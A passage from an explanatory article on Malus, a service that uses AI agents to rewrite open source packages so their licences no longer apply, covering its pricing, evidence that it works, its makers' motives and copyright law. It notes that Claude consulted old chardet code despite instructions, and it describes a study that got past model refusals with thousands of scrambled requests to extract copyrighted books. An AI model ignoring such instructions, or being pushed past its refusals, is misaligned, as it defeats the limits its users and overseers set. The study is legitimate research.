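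Maintainers can also respond without quitting. In November 2026 Asahi Linux, the project that brought Linux to Apple's own chips, announced that it would move all its code from the MIT licence to the GPL. Slashdot's *Asahi Linux Drops MIT and Goes Full GPL* (2026) quotes the project as saying that people had published its unfinished code without attribution, or used AI to rewrite it and hide its origin, in the hope of replacing the project and making money from it. The MIT licence requires anyone who copies the code to keep the author's notice, so Asahi's developers aren't quite right when they say that it allows all this.

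Asahi's developers are still writing and sharing code, which counts against the idea that everyone would walk away. But the GPL protects their code only against what a court would consider copying. If clean-room rewriting worked as MalusCorp advertises, the GPL would stop it no better than the MIT licence did. The stricter terms also make it harder for other open source projects to reuse Asahi's code, so open source can shrink even if nobody stops programming. Asahi had chosen the MIT licence partly so that the BSDs, a family of free operating systems with permissive licences, could reuse its work, and OpenBSD relies on Asahi's boot loader to run on Apple's chips.

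Malus would suffer too, because every order starts from a package that somebody else wrote. A customer who buys a replacement for version 3 will eventually want fixes and new features. If the maintainers have given up by then, there will be no version 4 to copy, and the customer will have to write their own.

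## How a paid order works, and what the company has earned

To place any Malus order, a customer uploads a dependency manifest, which for a JavaScript project is a file called package.json. MalusCorp also advertises support for the equivalent Python and Rust files, but a programmer who uploaded a Python list in March 2026 found that the site accepted only package.json. So at least that spring, Malus sold replacements only for JavaScript packages on npm.

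The site looks up each package's size on npm and uses it to work out a price. An order can include up to 50 packages of up to 10 MB each. The customer sees a quote, then pays on a Stripe page.

### What it costs

The price list on the site in March had two rules:

price of a package = size in kilobytes × $0.01, with a minimum of $0.01

price of an order = the sum of its packages, with a minimum of $0.50

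There was no base fee, but there was a 50-cent minimum, which according to the site was the smallest payment Stripe would process. 404 Media also gives the rate as one cent per kilobyte. The programmer with the Python list thought it looked more like a dollar per megabyte, about a tenth of that. The listed price of lodash, a popular collection of helper functions, supports the higher rate. Lodash takes up about 1.4 MB and was listed at $13.78, the price of 1,378 KB at one cent per kilobyte. At a dollar per megabyte, it would have cost about $1.40.

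The table shows the price of a small order. The sizes of the other four packages come from a sample list in the documentation of *phalus 0.6.1*, a free imitation of Malus that another developer published in March 2026.

| Package | What it does | Size | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| lodash | General helper functions | 1,378 KB | $13.78 |
| axios | Sends requests to websites | 430 KB | $4.30 |
| express | Runs a web server | 210 KB | $2.10 |
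| chalk | Colours text in a terminal | 41 KB | $0.41 |
| uuid | Generates unique identifiers | 14 KB | $0.14 |
| Whole order | | 2,073 KB | $20.73 |

A customer who wanted only uuid would pay the 50-cent minimum. The largest possible order, 50 packages of 10 MB, would cost a little over $5,000.

All five packages have the MIT licence, so this customer pays $20.73 for permission to leave out five copyright notices. A copyleft package of the same size would cost no more to replace, although its licence places much heavier obligations on a company. Some developers of AGPL software make their living by selling commercial licences to firms that can't accept the AGPL, and they would lose far more than Malus would earn if it sold such a firm a replacement.

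Size is also a poor measure of how hard a package is to rewrite. Lodash contains several copies of the same functions, including one large file, a compressed version of that file and hundreds of small files. The customer pays for all of them. A short encryption package might cost a few cents but be much harder to get right.

Packages also depend on other packages. Express uses about 30 others directly, and a project's package.json doesn't have to mention any of them. If the new express is to work without them, the AI has to replace their code too, for the same $2.10. Otherwise, the customer still has to comply with their open source licences. Nolan promised on stage to replace the complete list, which for a JavaScript program of moderate size can run to hundreds of packages, well over the limit for one order.

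### From specification to code

After the customer pays, one set of AI agents writes a specification of each package and a second set writes new code from it. According to 404 Media, Malus also tests the code's performance and scans it for common vulnerabilities. The customer receives the result under the MalusCorp-0 License, which requires no attribution and has no copyleft or other conditions.

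A separate program called phalus (Private Headless Automated License Uncoupling System) was built to reproduce Malus's procedure. Its developer calls Malus "satirical-but-functional". The phalus documentation describes the process in more detail, though Malus's own may differ. Users run phalus on their own computers and pay an AI company for the model. It has the same default limits of 50 packages and 10 MB.

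In phalus, the first agent reads a package's README file, published documentation, type definitions and release notes. (Type definitions list a package's functions and the kinds of data they accept and return.) The agent then writes a specification pack of ten documents:

1. an overview of the package's purpose
2. a list of every public function
3. a description of how each function behaves
4. unusual cases and how the package handles them
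5. settings and their default values
6. type definitions
7. error messages and codes
8. notes on compatibility with different platforms
9. test scenarios
10. the original's name, version, licence and size

The program records a digital fingerprint of each document and passes the pack to the second agent. In the sample log, both agents use the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. By default, they are separated only by working in different conversations, as in the left-pad demonstration, though a cautious user can run them in separate containers.

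Phalus then runs tests on the new code and compares it with the original, flagging anything more than 70% similar. But the tests come from the same specification as the code. If the first agent misdescribes how a function treats an empty list, the second agent will probably build the mistake into both the function and its test, and the test will pass. Phalus also withholds the original project's tests from the first agent, because they might reveal how the code works. This strengthens the clean-room claim, but it leaves the agents without the best available description of what the package does.

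### Does the first AI read the source code?

In the talk, the first AI reads source code, but the website says it reads only documentation. The evidence favours documentation for paid orders, because the site describes the automated service, while the talk shows something Ayrey and Nolan did by hand with a tiny package. The developer of phalus also understood Malus to work from documentation and built the copy to do the same. p.kaczmarek2 gives the same account in *Malus.sh*, on the electronics forum Elektroda. Both probably relied on the site, though, and nobody outside the company seems to have inspected how it processes an order.

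Keeping the source code out also takes some care. When an npm package includes type definitions, they are in the same archive as its code, so a program that downloads the archive to get the definitions also gets the source code. Phalus has a filter that rejects source files and logs each rejection. Malus may do something similar, but customers have only MalusCorp's word for it.

### The evidence that it works

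Visitors to the site in March could confirm the first half of the process. They uploaded a package.json, got a price and reached what looked like a genuine Stripe page. One asked what would happen if somebody paid.

The only first-hand account of whether the service works is from Nolan, who told 404 Media in April that "it works". The article calls it fully functional, but its reporter doesn't describe placing an order or speaking to a customer.

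Other reports add little to this. Tangermann, in *Devious New AI Tool “Clones” Software*, mentions "real paying customers", but relies on 404 Media's reporting. The OECD's *AI Tools Enable Cloning and Privatization of Open-Source Software, Raising IP Concerns* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes Malus as operational and counts the harm as already happening. The entry's text is labelled as AI-generated, and it mentions no order or injured developer. On Elektroda, p.kaczmarek2 writes that the site can rewrite a module, but shows no rewritten code.

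The evidence that the service is fake is weaker still. The news article that took Malus for a fake service didn't report a failed order. A forum user pointed to the site's many dead links as a sign that it was satire. Some of those links may well be jokes, since the footer advertises a product called "Emergency AGPL Removal". A site with dead links can also still have a working checkout.

Customers who pay therefore probably receive code. Nolan has said so publicly under his own name, and taking the money without delivering anything would be fraud. A complaint from a cheated customer would have drawn interest while the site was in the news, but none seems to have surfaced.

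No independent test of the code quality of a delivered order has appeared, which is surprising because a test would be cheap. A buyer could order a replacement for Lodash for $13.78, run Lodash's original public tests on it, and count the failures. Left-pad would cost only 50 cents, but it is so small that testing its replacement wouldn't prove much.

### What coding agents can do now

By early 2026, AI was already becoming able to write a whole package without serious bugs, though much of the scepticism about Malus rested on the idea that it couldn't. In December 2025, Willison had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 port a library for reading web pages from Python to JavaScript. It took two initial prompts, a few small follow-ups and about four hours, during which he also did other things. The model wrote 9,000 lines of code that passed 9,200 tests. Models have improved a lot since then.

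By autumn 2026, people were also using AI to copy commercial software. Koebler (2026), in *‘Reverse-Engineer Anything’ Is the New Wild West of AI*, reported that cloned and decompiled programs (those turned back into something like source code) were going viral. Tom's Hardware's *Disgruntled software developers start ambitious open-source revolt* describes OccupySaaS, a project whose developers use AI to clone paid services such as Salesforce. MalusCorp offers to do roughly the same with software written by volunteers.

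But Malus's agents have a harder task than Willison's model did. That model was translating an existing program and could check its work against thousands of tests written by people. If Malus works as advertised, its second agent has only a description that another AI wrote from the documentation.

A closer comparison comes from a programmer who had an AI rebuild a 1970s mainframe program using only its documentation and text screens. The new version was very convincing, but the programmer advised spending 75% of the time on tools for checking it.

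Careful checking would be difficult at Malus's prices. At OpenAI's list prices, Willison's port would have cost nearly $30, mostly because the model kept rereading its earlier work as it fixed mistakes. Malus would charge perhaps $3 or $4 for a package with that much code. AI can probably write a good replacement for most packages on npm, but a customer who pays a few dollars for one should expect to do much of the testing.

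### Who maintains the copy

Even a perfect replacement starts to go out of date once it is delivered. Mike McQuaid, who develops Homebrew, a popular tool for installing open source software, told 404 Media that open source is an ongoing relationship. Its users get security patches, bug fixes, support for new platforms and the benefit of what maintainers have learned from years of dealing with problems. He called a clean-room copy "a snapshot with none of the maintenance" and compared it to a fork (a separate copy of a project) that nobody understands.

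The problem is clearest in security. Companies usually learn about flaws in their packages from scanners that compare package names and versions with a public list of known flaws. If a researcher finds that express mishandles a certain kind of web address, every company that uses express gets a warning and, usually, a new version to install. A company with a Malus copy gets neither. The copy may share the flaw, as with Log4j, but the scanner will report no problems because the copy isn't on the list.

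The customer could buy a new copy each time the original changes. For the five packages in the table, monthly replacements would cost about $249 a year, a small expense for a company. But the AI rewrites the code from scratch for each order, so each copy could have different bugs, and the customer would have to test everything again. An update from the original maintainers usually changes only a few lines.

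The customer could also have its own coding agents maintain the copy. This option has improved since McQuaid spoke in April, because an agent can now read an unfamiliar package, find a bug and fix it even if nobody at the company knows the code. His complaint that nobody knows how the code works therefore has less force now. Somebody still has to notice the bug, though, and a package with one user will have fewer people looking for bugs than one with millions.

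How much the lack of updates matters depends on the package. Left-pad hardly needs maintenance, and a company might be better off writing its own ten lines of code. One programmer said their company was already rewriting MediatR, a library for Microsoft's .NET system, because it had become a paid product and was little more than a simple design pattern. For software that deals with encryption or new versions of web browsers, updates are a large part of what users want, so a one-off copy is a bad purchase even if it's cheap.

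### The real company

The site's fine print lists the seller as MalusCorp International Holdings Ltd., which is fictional. The money goes to a real limited liability company (LLC), a common type of American business whose owners don't normally have to pay its debts themselves. Nolan confirmed to 404 Media that the LLC exists and has a bank account, but 404 Media doesn't give its registered name or state. A customer with a complaint might have to start with the name on their card statement.

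The only known terms of sale are those MalusCorp publishes in character. The LLC has earned so little that it could hardly pay for a customer's copyright lawsuit. It also wouldn't fully protect Ayrey and Nolan, because people who personally infringe a copyright can still be liable for it.

The only figure for Malus's earnings comes from Nolan, who told 404 Media that the company was profitable, with "probably hundreds" of dollars so far. The article does not specify whether this means sales, profit or the bank balance. Reports elsewhere that Malus has made hundreds of dollars are based on this remark.

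If Nolan meant sales, the figure would represent roughly 10 to 45 orders like the one in the table. Each order could plausibly make a profit. The same five packages would use an estimated 300,000 tokens, the small units of text that AI companies charge for, according to Phalus's documentation. Even at $15 per million tokens, a typical price at the time for text written by a mid-range model, they would cost $4.50. Stripe's standard fee would be about another 90 cents, leaving about $15 of the $20.73. On a minimum order of 50 cents, Stripe would keep about 31 cents.

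Such a profit leaves out the makers' time and perhaps the cost of having a company. Delaware charges an LLC $300 a year, and California charges at least $800. A few hundred dollars in sales might not have covered the fee, depending on where Ayrey and Nolan registered their company.

Companies already pay to deal with the problem Malus claims to solve. Ayrey says in the talk that some spend millions of dollars on software that scans their open source packages. But a company that spends that much to comply with licences is unlikely to trust a supplier that jokes about fleeing to international waters. A less cautious company doesn't need Malus, because its programmers can give the same instructions to the coding agents they already use.

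### Since April 2026

The 404 Media article also seems to be the latest first-hand account of Malus taking orders. No one has since reported that the service has closed, but it is uncertain whether it still takes orders in December 2026.

No lawsuit or takedown demand against Malus has come to light. This is weak evidence that its product is legal, because a maintainer would struggle to find a copy to complain about. American takedown notices apply to material that people can reach online, such as a copied program on a public website. Malus delivers its code privately, so the maintainer of lodash wouldn't know that somebody had ordered a replacement and couldn't compare it with the original. American authors must also register their copyright before they can sue over it, and many open source developers never do. Even a maintainer who could sue would be suing a company that may have only a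 few hundred dollars.

Closing Malus wouldn't stop the practice either. The host of The PrimeTime predicted that if the site came down, somebody would put it back up. A company can already use phalus to run the whole process on its own computers, which leaves no seller for a maintainer to sue and no payment record to show that it happened.

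## Why Ayrey and Nolan say they made it real

On stage, Nolan connects Malus to Stripe because he wants to get rich. But speaking as himself to 404 Media in April 2026, he said it was "important for us" that a payment should produce real code, because people would have dismissed pure satire, as he says they dismissed his research on open source. The article quotes Ayrey only from the talk, and no similar explanation from him has appeared elsewhere. Nolan's is therefore the only stated motive for opening a working shop, and it has more to do with jobs than with licences.

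### The people Nolan wants to persuade

Nolan is aiming at his own community. He told the FOSDEM audience that he had been coming for about a decade and that it was probably his favourite open source conference. Ayrey had never been to one. Nolan told 404 Media that the people who dismissed his research were open source workers who thought they were too special and too intelligent to be laid off.

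These workers like to say that open source has won, because 80 or 90% of applications depend on it. Nolan doesn't dispute that companies depend on it, but he denies that this is a victory for the people who write it. He thinks companies exploit huge numbers of workers, who convince themselves they are winning because Google uses their code. In his view, these workers treat an open source licence as proof that their work is ethical, even if the code ends up in weapons used for war crimes. He says they still insist everything is fine when a chief technology officer drops a library and their friends suffer for it.

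He is right that a licence can't make software ethical. The Open Source Initiative approves a licence only if it allows people to use the program for any purpose, so a licence that forbids military use doesn't meet its definition of open source.

His point about companies dropping projects has some independent support. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was the main early sponsor of the programming language Rust, and in August 2020 it laid off about 250 people, including many who worked on Rust. *Anchor Sponsor Firms in Open Source Software Ecosystems* (2025) compares what happened next in open source Rust libraries with a simulation based on the earlier trend. Twenty weeks after the layoffs, the number of new projects being started and the number of newcomers were both over 20% lower than expected, so the decision affected many people Mozilla had never employed.

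This is a single case from the first year of the pandemic, and Rust recovered. In February 2021, Amazon, Google, Huawei and Microsoft joined Mozilla in setting up a foundation to support it. Nolan could reply that Rust's developers had only replaced one corporate sponsor with several.

According to 404 Media, Nolan made Malus so that developers would feel the danger. Developers can easily read a research paper about layoffs as being about other people, but maintainers who upload a list containing their own package can see what it would cost to replace their work, which is 50 cents for a small package. He hoped this would make them "think critically about their position".

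### Control through labour

Much of this was already in Nolan's research. At an earlier FOSDEM, he gave a talk called *Winners and Losers in FOSS*, in which he presented a paper he wrote in 2021 about who benefits from free and open source software. In the paper, he argues that institutions control this software mainly through labour and less through copyright.

Suppose a company employs six of the ten most active developers of an open source database. Anyone may copy and change the code, but the company decides what those six work on, which gives it much of the control it would have if it owned the code. The database gets the features the company's customers want, while a bug that affects only volunteers may wait for years. If the company loses interest, it can move all six developers to another project.

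If copyright was never the main source of power over open source, losing it alone shouldn't change much, but AI also supplies labour. A company used to need a project's developers, whether it paid them or not. With AI, it can have its own version written and altered to order. In the sales pitch on stage, Nolan's character promises customers total control over software tailored to their work. Maintainers would then lose their bargaining power as well as their licence. Nolan didn't make this connection in the interview, but it would explain why someone who thinks developers put too much faith in licences built a service for removing them.

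In a passage that a reader quoted on Slashdot, MalusCorp accepts that "exploitative" is a fair description of its business, and says the same of every company that uses open source without contributing back. Nolan says much the same about the technology industry in the interview. He differs from MalusCorp mainly in how he treats developers. MalusCorp thanks them for their generosity in its open letter, with some mockery, while Nolan, speaking as himself, accuses them of deceiving themselves.

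His complaint that they dismissed his research is hard to check. FOSDEM gave the earlier talk a 50-minute slot in its main track, so the organisers at least took it seriously. He may mean that people listened and then carried on as before.

### MongoDB and TruffleHog

On stage, Ayrey and Nolan trace the talk to a grievance of Ayrey's. During the sales pitch, Nolan says Ayrey first suggested the talk after the database company MongoDB took 700 rules from the AGPL-licensed TruffleHog and released them under the Apache licence. Ayrey agrees, adding that MongoDB used AI tools, that it was messy enough to copy some of the original code, and that there was a real email exchange about it. The scene is scripted, but MongoDB is a real company and Ayrey presents the accusation as fact.

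A program like TruffleHog needs a rule for each kind of password or key it looks for. For example, many Amazon access keys are 20 characters long and begin with AKIA, so the program can search for that pattern. One rule is easy to write, but writing hundreds and keeping them correct as services change their keys takes a lot of work.

Ayrey and Nolan don't name the MongoDB product, but it is very probably Kingfisher, a scanner that MongoDB released in 2025. It does the same job as TruffleHog, and It's FOSS's *MongoDB Launches an Open Source Real-Time Secret Scanner* says that it came with "over 700 built-in detection rules". MongoDB gives it a different origin in *Introducing Kingfisher*, saying that it began as a modified copy of Nosey Parker, a scanner that already had the Apache licence. The Stack, a technology news site, reports that the security firm Praetorian developed Nosey Parker.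 MongoDB mentions TruffleHog only as a competitor that was slower in the company's own speed tests.

Both accounts could be true, since MongoDB could have started from Nosey Parker and then added rules from TruffleHog. But Nosey Parker had its own rules, so if Kingfisher launched with only slightly more than 700 in total, it is unlikely that 700 came from TruffleHog. Nolan may have mistaken the advertised total for the number copied.

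MongoDB doesn't seem to have answered the accusation publicly, and no one seems to have published a comparison of the two programs. Both programs' code is public, so a programmer could compare them, but similar rules alone wouldn't prove much. Amazon decides what its keys look like, so any two rules for finding them will resemble each other. Identical mistakes or comments would be better evidence, because two programmers are unlikely to write the same ones independently.

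If Ayrey is right about the copied code, this was ordinary copyright infringement, not the clean-room copying that Malus offers. The experience would still have shown him how close a company could come to getting away with it.

MongoDB would also have known the AGPL's purpose, because it used that licence for its own database until 2018. It then switched to a stricter one to stop cloud companies from selling the database as a service without sharing their code. Most of Nolan's examples involve a corporation and an unpaid volunteer, but Ayrey's company has investors, and Kingfisher competes with its products.

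### Whether the two men want the same thing

According to a forum user who had looked at both men's posts, Ayrey wrote on Twitter that he still couldn't believe Nolan had "hooked it up to Stripe". If the report is accurate, Ayrey may have been serious, or he may have been continuing the joke, since he says almost the same thing in the play. He can't have found out during the talk, because he was performing a prepared scene about it. Nolan's phrase "important for us" also suggests they decided together. The post is some evidence that the payment link was Nolan's idea, but poor evidence that Ayrey opposed it.

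Ayrey and Nolan agree that AI copying threatens open source and that developers should take it seriously, but their complaints call for different solutions. By Ayrey's account, a larger company ignored his licence, so he would benefit if courts or legislators decided that an AI rewrite still counts as a copy. That would do little for the people Nolan worries about, because even the strictest licence doesn't stop a company from laying off the developers who maintain a project.

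Neither man seems to have proposed a remedy. The same forum user says that Nolan often replied to people who discussed the talk or the site, and asked them whether this kind of copying should be legal and how to protect the future of open source. These questions fit his stated aim of making people think.

The talk's one hint comes when Nolan complains about companies that have contributors sign over their copyright. He makes an exception for foundations that use it to represent those contributors, and favourably mentions the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that enforces the GPL. But a foundation can enforce copyright only against someone who infringes it. His 2021 paper would support a different approach, in which developers organise as workers and bargain with the companies that depend on them. Their bargaining position would have been stronger before those companies could get AI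 to do the work.

### The theory that they want a lawsuit

The forum user concluded from this that Ayrey and Nolan are willing to risk being sued to force the issue into court. On Slashdot, another user wondered if they hope people will run leaked commercial code through Malus, so that the code's owners sue and a judge has to decide. Both users are guessing, since neither man seems to have said this, and Nolan doesn't give it as a reason in the interview.

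The Slashdot version doesn't fit how Malus works, because the site looks up packages on npm and a customer can't give it a leaked copy of Windows. The simpler version is more plausible, because the makers have put their own names to a service that invites legal trouble. But people who wanted a test case would probably rewrite a well-known GPL program, publish the result and tell the original author, whereas Malus delivers its copies privately.

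Ayrey couldn't offer TruffleHog as the victim either, because American courts won't hear a case in which both sides are secretly working together. MongoDB was a real opponent, but no lawsuit between the companies has come to light. Such a case would also have been a poor test of clean-room copying if MongoDB's tools had simply copied some of the code. Ayrey and Nolan may accept the risk of a lawsuit, but they have done little to bring one about.

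### Whether the shop had to be real

A working shop proves some things that the left-pad demonstration couldn't. Ayrey and Nolan chose left-pad themselves and did the work by hand, whereas a shop has to handle whatever packages strangers choose. It also shows that the buyer needs no skill and very little money. It doesn't yet show that companies want the service, since a few hundred dollars could all have come from curious programmers. And it shows little about layoffs, because a company can replace lodash without ever having employed anyone to work on it.

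Nolan's prediction about satire hasn't held up well. Malus became widely known in March, when many people took it for a joke, and Willison meant "brutal satire" as praise. The developers who spoke to 404 Media in April didn't need a real business to take the idea seriously. McQuaid, the Homebrew developer, said that people were already doing this whether or not Malus was satire. Dan Blanchard had used the AI model Claude to rewrite a Python library called chardet, which he then released under a looser licence. He thought someone would probably build a real Malus eventually, and apparently didn't know that someone already had. He gave his rewrite away for free, and it still led to a public dispute with chardet's original author.

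The payment link helped Nolan get attention, since the 404 Media article is largely about Malus being a working service. But little of that attention seems to have gone to his argument about labour. In a 66-comment thread about the article on the discussion site PieFed, people argued about training data and talked about feeding Windows into the service, but nobody discussed the layoffs. One person still called Malus fake, and another thought that once the makers take money for the service, "it stops being satire". These readers may not be the workers Nolan had in mind, but people will naturally argue about licences when a service removes them.

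He could have made his case without selling anything. The site could have quoted a price, led customers to a checkout page and explained the joke there, although sceptics could then have said that the last step wouldn't have worked. A better option was to have AI rewrite a hundred popular packages, run the original tests on the copies and publish the scores. This would have been more convincing than a shop because the scores would have shown how good the copies were. Ayrey and Nolan could have kept the code to themselves, so that no company could use it to avoid crediting a maintainer.

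By selling the copies, Malus does to maintainers what Nolan criticises companies for doing. The harm is tiny at this scale, and most customers probably avoided nothing more than having to include a copyright notice. But nobody asked the maintainers whether they wanted their work used this way, and the 404 Media article doesn't mention any plan to share the money with them. A few hundred dollars wouldn't have helped them much, but giving it to them would have set Malus apart from the companies it mocks.

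## Whether the code sold is free of the original licence

A customer who has Malus replace lodash pays $13.78 to avoid including a copyright notice. If the new code still counts in law as a copy of lodash, the MIT licence still applies and the customer has wasted the money. MalusCorp says its code is "legally distinct". In *“Malus”: Is Copyleft Dead?*, Heather Meeker, a lawyer who specialises in open source, took the phrase as a sign that the site was fake, because she thought no real company would be foolish enough to promise this.

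The promise holds only if the new code contains none of the original author's protected expression, the use of two AI agents is good evidence of this, and MalusCorp has the right to license the result. No court seems to have ruled on an AI clean room. The intellectual property firm Marks & Clerk warns in *Can AI legally clone open source*, its article about Malus, that the method may infringe. The best guidance comes from older software cases and from a dispute over the Python library chardet.

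### What counts as copying

In an American court, the owner of a program must show that the defendant copied it and that the new program took a significant amount of its protected expression, which is called substantial similarity. Owners rarely have a witness to the copying, so they usually prove it indirectly, by showing that the defendant had access to the original and that the two programs are more alike than chance would explain. Anyone can download an npm package, so access is easy to show, and a case about a Malus copy would mostly be about similarity.

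Some similarity is innocent, because two programs that do the same job efficiently will often do it in the same way. In *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992), a federal appeals court set out a test that allows for this. The judge describes the original program at several levels, from its general purpose down to individual lines. At each level, the judge removes ideas, anything needed for efficiency or to meet outside requirements, and anything in the public domain, then compares what remains with the new program. A small utility package may have very little left to compare.

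The case also shows that a company can end its infringement by rewriting the copied code. Altai had hired a programmer from Computer Associates, who brought code with him and used it for about 30% of an Altai program. When Altai found out, it locked the code away and had eight other programmers replace the copied parts, working from a description, which took about six months. Altai had to pay $364,444 for the old version, but the court ruled that the new one didn't infringe.

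In its dispute with Intel, NEC couldn't plausibly deny access, because its own engineer had studied Intel's microcode. The outside contractor's clean-room version worked more like a control experiment, showing which similarities would arise from the job itself. A model trained on the original package couldn't serve as such a control.

A replacement package also has to copy some things deliberately. If a program calls lodash's "debounce" function, the replacement needs a function with the same name that accepts the same inputs in the same order. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the US Supreme Court ruled that Google's copying of about 11,500 lines of declarations, the code that specifies such names and inputs, was fair use. It didn't decide whether copyright covers them. Google had used them to build a new smartphone platform, but a court might be less sympathetic to a direct substitute. The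 EU's Court of Justice ruled in *SAS Institute v. World Programming* (2012) that copyright doesn't protect what a program does.

For most small packages, a rewrite that shares only names and behaviour with the original is probably lawful. Whether a particular Malus order meets that description depends on the code Malus delivers, and nobody has published any of it.

### The rewrite of chardet

Chardet, a library that guesses which character encoding a text uses, has been through a similar process in public. Computers store letters as numbers, and a program that assumes the wrong encoding displays gibberish. Mark Pilgrim translated chardet by hand from Mozilla's code and released it in 2006 under the LGPL. He left the public internet in 2011, and Dan Blanchard has been responsible for every release since July 2012.

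The LGPL requires changes to a library to stay open, and that rule kept chardet out of Python's standard library, the code that comes with the language. Blanchard wrote in 2021 that he would change the licence if he could (quoted in Corbet, 2026, *The relicensing of chardet*).

At the beginning of March 2026, Blanchard released version 7.0.0 under the MIT licence, calling it a rewrite from the ground up. The rewrite took roughly five days, according to *Clean room coding in the age of AI*, an article by the law firm Reed Smith. In Blanchard's account, quoted in *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation* (Willison, 2026), he worked out a design document, opened an empty repository with no access to the old source, and told Claude not to base anything on LGPL or GPL code, then reviewed and tested everything Claude wrote. According to release notes cited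 by a reader of Corbet's article, the new version was 30 times as fast as the old one, and its accuracy on the project's tests rose from 88.2% to 98.1%.

Pilgrim came back to object that the maintainers had no right to change the licence, because they had had "ample exposure" to the old code and using an AI gave them no additional rights. Blanchard conceded that he knew the old code well and hadn't followed a traditional clean-room process. But he argued that a clean room is only a way to ensure that new code isn't derived from old code, and that he could show his wasn't by measuring the result.

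He used JPlag, a tool for detecting plagiarised code. Version 7.0.0 had a maximum similarity of 1.29% to the previous release and 0.64% to version 1.1, while the figures for other releases were mostly between 80% and 93%. ShiftMag's *License Laundering and the Death of Clean Room* gives an average similarity of 0.04% to the old code. A commenter on Hacker News found the low overlap convincing because two programs that detect encodings would need some similar code anyway.

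JPlag turns each program into a sequence of structural elements, such as loops and assignments, and looks for matching stretches. Renaming the variables doesn't affect the result, but a more thorough rearrangement can. Corbet points out that a translation of chardet into the programming language Lisp would also score low, though most people would agree that it was derived from the original. Chardet's own history supports his point, since Pilgrim's Python version was a translation of Mozilla's code but probably shared little text with it. A program can also score low overall and still contain a small function that someone copied in full.

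Willison found in Claude's published plan that Claude had looked at a file from the old code, a list of character sets and their properties. Copyright doesn't protect facts about character sets, so this probably matters less as copying than as evidence that the instructions didn't stop Claude from looking at the old code.

Richard Fontana, a lawyer who helped write version 3 of the GPL and LGPL, saw no basis for requiring version 7.0.0 to stay under the LGPL. As far as he knew, nobody had identified protected material that survived from earlier versions. Meeker, in *The Chardet Controversy*, thinks Fontana's conclusion is probably right as a matter of copyright. Exposure to the earlier code would help Pilgrim prove copying, but he would still have to show what Blanchard or Claude copied.

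Malus claims to follow a stricter procedure than Blanchard did but offers much less evidence.

| | Chardet 7.0.0 | A Malus order, as advertised |
|---|---|---|
| Who specifies the program | Blanchard, its maintainer for over a decade | An AI agent that reads only documentation |
| Who writes the code | Claude | A second AI agent |
| Old source read during the job | At least one file | None |
| Similarity to the original | Blanchard published JPlag results | No published results |
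| Record of the work | Plans and code are public | Nothing public |
| Human review | Blanchard reviewed every part | None advertised |

Blanchard's critics could find the lapse only because he had published so much.

### The training data objection

Malus separates its two agents so that the second never receives the source code. The training data objection is that the underlying model may already have been trained on that code. AI companies train their models on enormous amounts of public code, which almost certainly includes the popular npm packages. Those packages probably appear many times, since programmers often upload copies of their dependencies with their own projects.

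The specification could then lead the model to reproduce code it has memorised. In phalus, the free imitation of Malus, the documents that go to the second agent include the original package's name. Putting the agents in separate conversations, or even on separate computers, doesn't prevent such copying, because the memorised code would be in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Malus also couldn't easily prove that a package was missing from the training data, which AI companies rarely disclose.

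Defenders of AI rewriting reply that training a model differs from running it. A reader of LWN (2025) argued that the training program has access to the code but the program that runs the model doesn't. On this view, the model has learned to write JavaScript much as a programmer does, by reading other people's work, and has no file to copy from. The code it produces is what matters, and anyone can compare that with the original.

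The argument about access is weak. In 1976 a judge found that George Harrison had subconsciously copied "He's So Fine" when he wrote "My Sweet Lord", even though he didn't need a recording in front of him to do it. If a model can reproduce a text, it makes little difference that the text isn't stored as a file. The argument about output is much stronger, because code that doesn't resemble lodash doesn't infringe its copyright, even if the model that wrote the code has memorised lodash.

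Courts have so far dealt mainly with the companies that train models. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) summarises two American rulings that training can be fair use, with limits. In both cases, the judges noted that the plaintiffs had no compelling evidence of copying in the models' output. In a case against OpenAI, a German court ruled that memorised works inside a model can themselves be infringing copies. That ruling was under appeal when the study appeared. If it stands, it will mostly affect AI companies, because Malus customers receive only the output. Their risk depends on how often models reproduce what they have memorised.

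### How much of a book a model can reproduce

Ahmed and colleagues tested this with books. In August and September 2025, they tried to extract thirteen books, eleven of them still in copyright, from four commercial models. They worked in two stages:

1. They gave the model the opening of a book and asked it to continue word for word. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers sent up to 10,000 scrambled versions of the request, with odd capitals and symbols in place of letters, until one worked.
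2. If an unbroken match covered at least 60% of the passage that should have come next, they repeatedly asked for more, without supplying any more of the book.

They then searched the output for long passages that matched the book almost exactly and calculated

share extracted = matching words in passages of at least 100 words / total words in the book.

The best results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* were as follows.

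| Model | Scrambled requests needed | Share extracted | Longest passage | Cost of second stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 0 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also produced more than 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. Most of the other experiments yielded 10% or less. GPT-4.1 refused to continue past the first chapter of *Harry Potter*, so its 4% may reflect a safeguard more than how little it had memorised. As a check, the researchers tried a novel published after the models' training had ended. All four models failed at the first stage, which suggests the long passages in the other tests were memorised.

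The study undermines the claim that a running model has no access to its training data. The models tested could reproduce thousands of words from a book after seeing only its opening, and the companies' safeguards didn't reliably prevent this.

The study is much weaker evidence of how often a Malus order would contain copied code. The researchers chose mostly books that an earlier study had found to be heavily memorised, and they asked for the original words, whereas Malus asks for a new program. Because of the 100-word minimum, an exact copy of a package as short as left-pad would score zero. A short match in code also may not come from memory, since there are a limited number of sensible ways to pad a line of text.

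Models can memorise code. In 2021 a programmer got GitHub's Copilot, an early AI coding assistant, to reproduce a function from the game *Quake III Arena*, including the swearing in its comments. The game's code is under the GPL. But the function was unusually famous, and one example doesn't show how often models memorise code.

A better test would run a few hundred popular packages through the whole Malus procedure and compare the results with the originals. It could also include packages released after the model's training ended. If the copies of older packages were much closer to their originals than the copies of newer ones, the likely reason would be the model having memorised the older code. The objection about training data mostly doesn't apply to new packages, but most companies want to replace packages they have relied on for years.

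Until someone runs such a test, the use of two agents proves very little about any well-known package. A customer who wants evidence should compare the delivered code with the public original and keep the results. The 70% threshold in phalus is far too lenient for this, because half-copied code could still pass.

### Who can license the output

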